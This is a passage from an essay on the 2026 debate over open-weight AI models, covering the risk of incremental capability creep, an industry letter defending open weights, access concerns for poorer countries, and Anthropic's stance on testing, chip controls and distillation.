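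The reply with the widest consequences comes from Wallace and colleagues, who warn that small steps add up. If open developers accept any model that is no more than 2 points better than the best published one, six releases can raise the floor by 12 points without any single developer doing anything that looks reckless. That is more than the gap between open models and the frontier in early 2026. A fixed threshold avoids this because it compares every model with the same level.

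The argument can therefore justify loosening a restriction on a closed model that adds nothing to the floor, because the company can tighten it again if that turns out to be a mistake. But it is a poor reason to publish weights slightly stronger than any released before.

### The case for a high floor

Many companies want to protect freely available AI. "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter dated July 24, 2026, had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison. Microsoft organised it, and Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation signed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Kimi K3 prompted the letter. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation.

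The signatories argue that closed models can still be breached or misused, and can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a few companies control the best AI, they become "single points of failure" and face less competition. With open weights, a broad community can study a model's behaviour, find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in the summer, every customer lost access for more than two weeks. Nobody could have taken GLM-5.2 away from its users, because its weights are public. Open weights also help research on safeguards, which often requires training a model in ways that its owner would not allow through a paid service. But when researchers find a weakness in a published model, the developer can fix only the next version, and attackers can keep using the old one.

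Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, considers how restricting open weights would affect poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer AI chips. China and the United States together have 49 such regions, compared with 52 in the rest of the world. A country that cannot train its own models can still download one and adapt it. If rich countries restrict open weights and offer no supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies and suppliers outside Western rules, where there is less oversight.

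The evidence that restrictions displace activity is mixed. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which shows that buyers look for ways around controls. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is about office workers who ignore company rules on public chatbots, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if governments stopped new weights from being published. Existing open models would still be available, so people denied a new model would probably use those first.

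Gomes would govern the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running and an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. Developers could then publish weights widely, and the authorities would check how people used them. Gomes acknowledges the problem of older hardware, which can run a model like Kimi K2.

### Anthropic's position

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei replied three days later that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not address the danger, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them.

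He supports three other measures that would affect the floor. Stricter chip controls would slow the training of new Chinese models. A crackdown on large-scale distillation would make it harder to copy the leading models. Of the three, only mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, could hold the floor below a chosen level, and only if developers were barred from releasing the weights of models that failed.

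All the parties have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, and K3 offered something close to them at a much lower price. Amodei concedes that a ban would have shielded companies like his, but denies that this was ever his aim. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei's measures against distillation would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

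The signatories' interests are equally clear. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out those chips. The letter defends distillation as a legitimate technique, which suits companies that want to train their models on the outputs of stronger ones. Google and OpenAI, whose best models are closed, did not sign at first but later did.

The two sides come closest on testing. Amodei noted that recent industry proposals would test the most capable models whatever their origin, and exempt weaker models built by start-ups and universities. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so Beijing would have to impose it on companies like Moonshot and Z.ai. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too.
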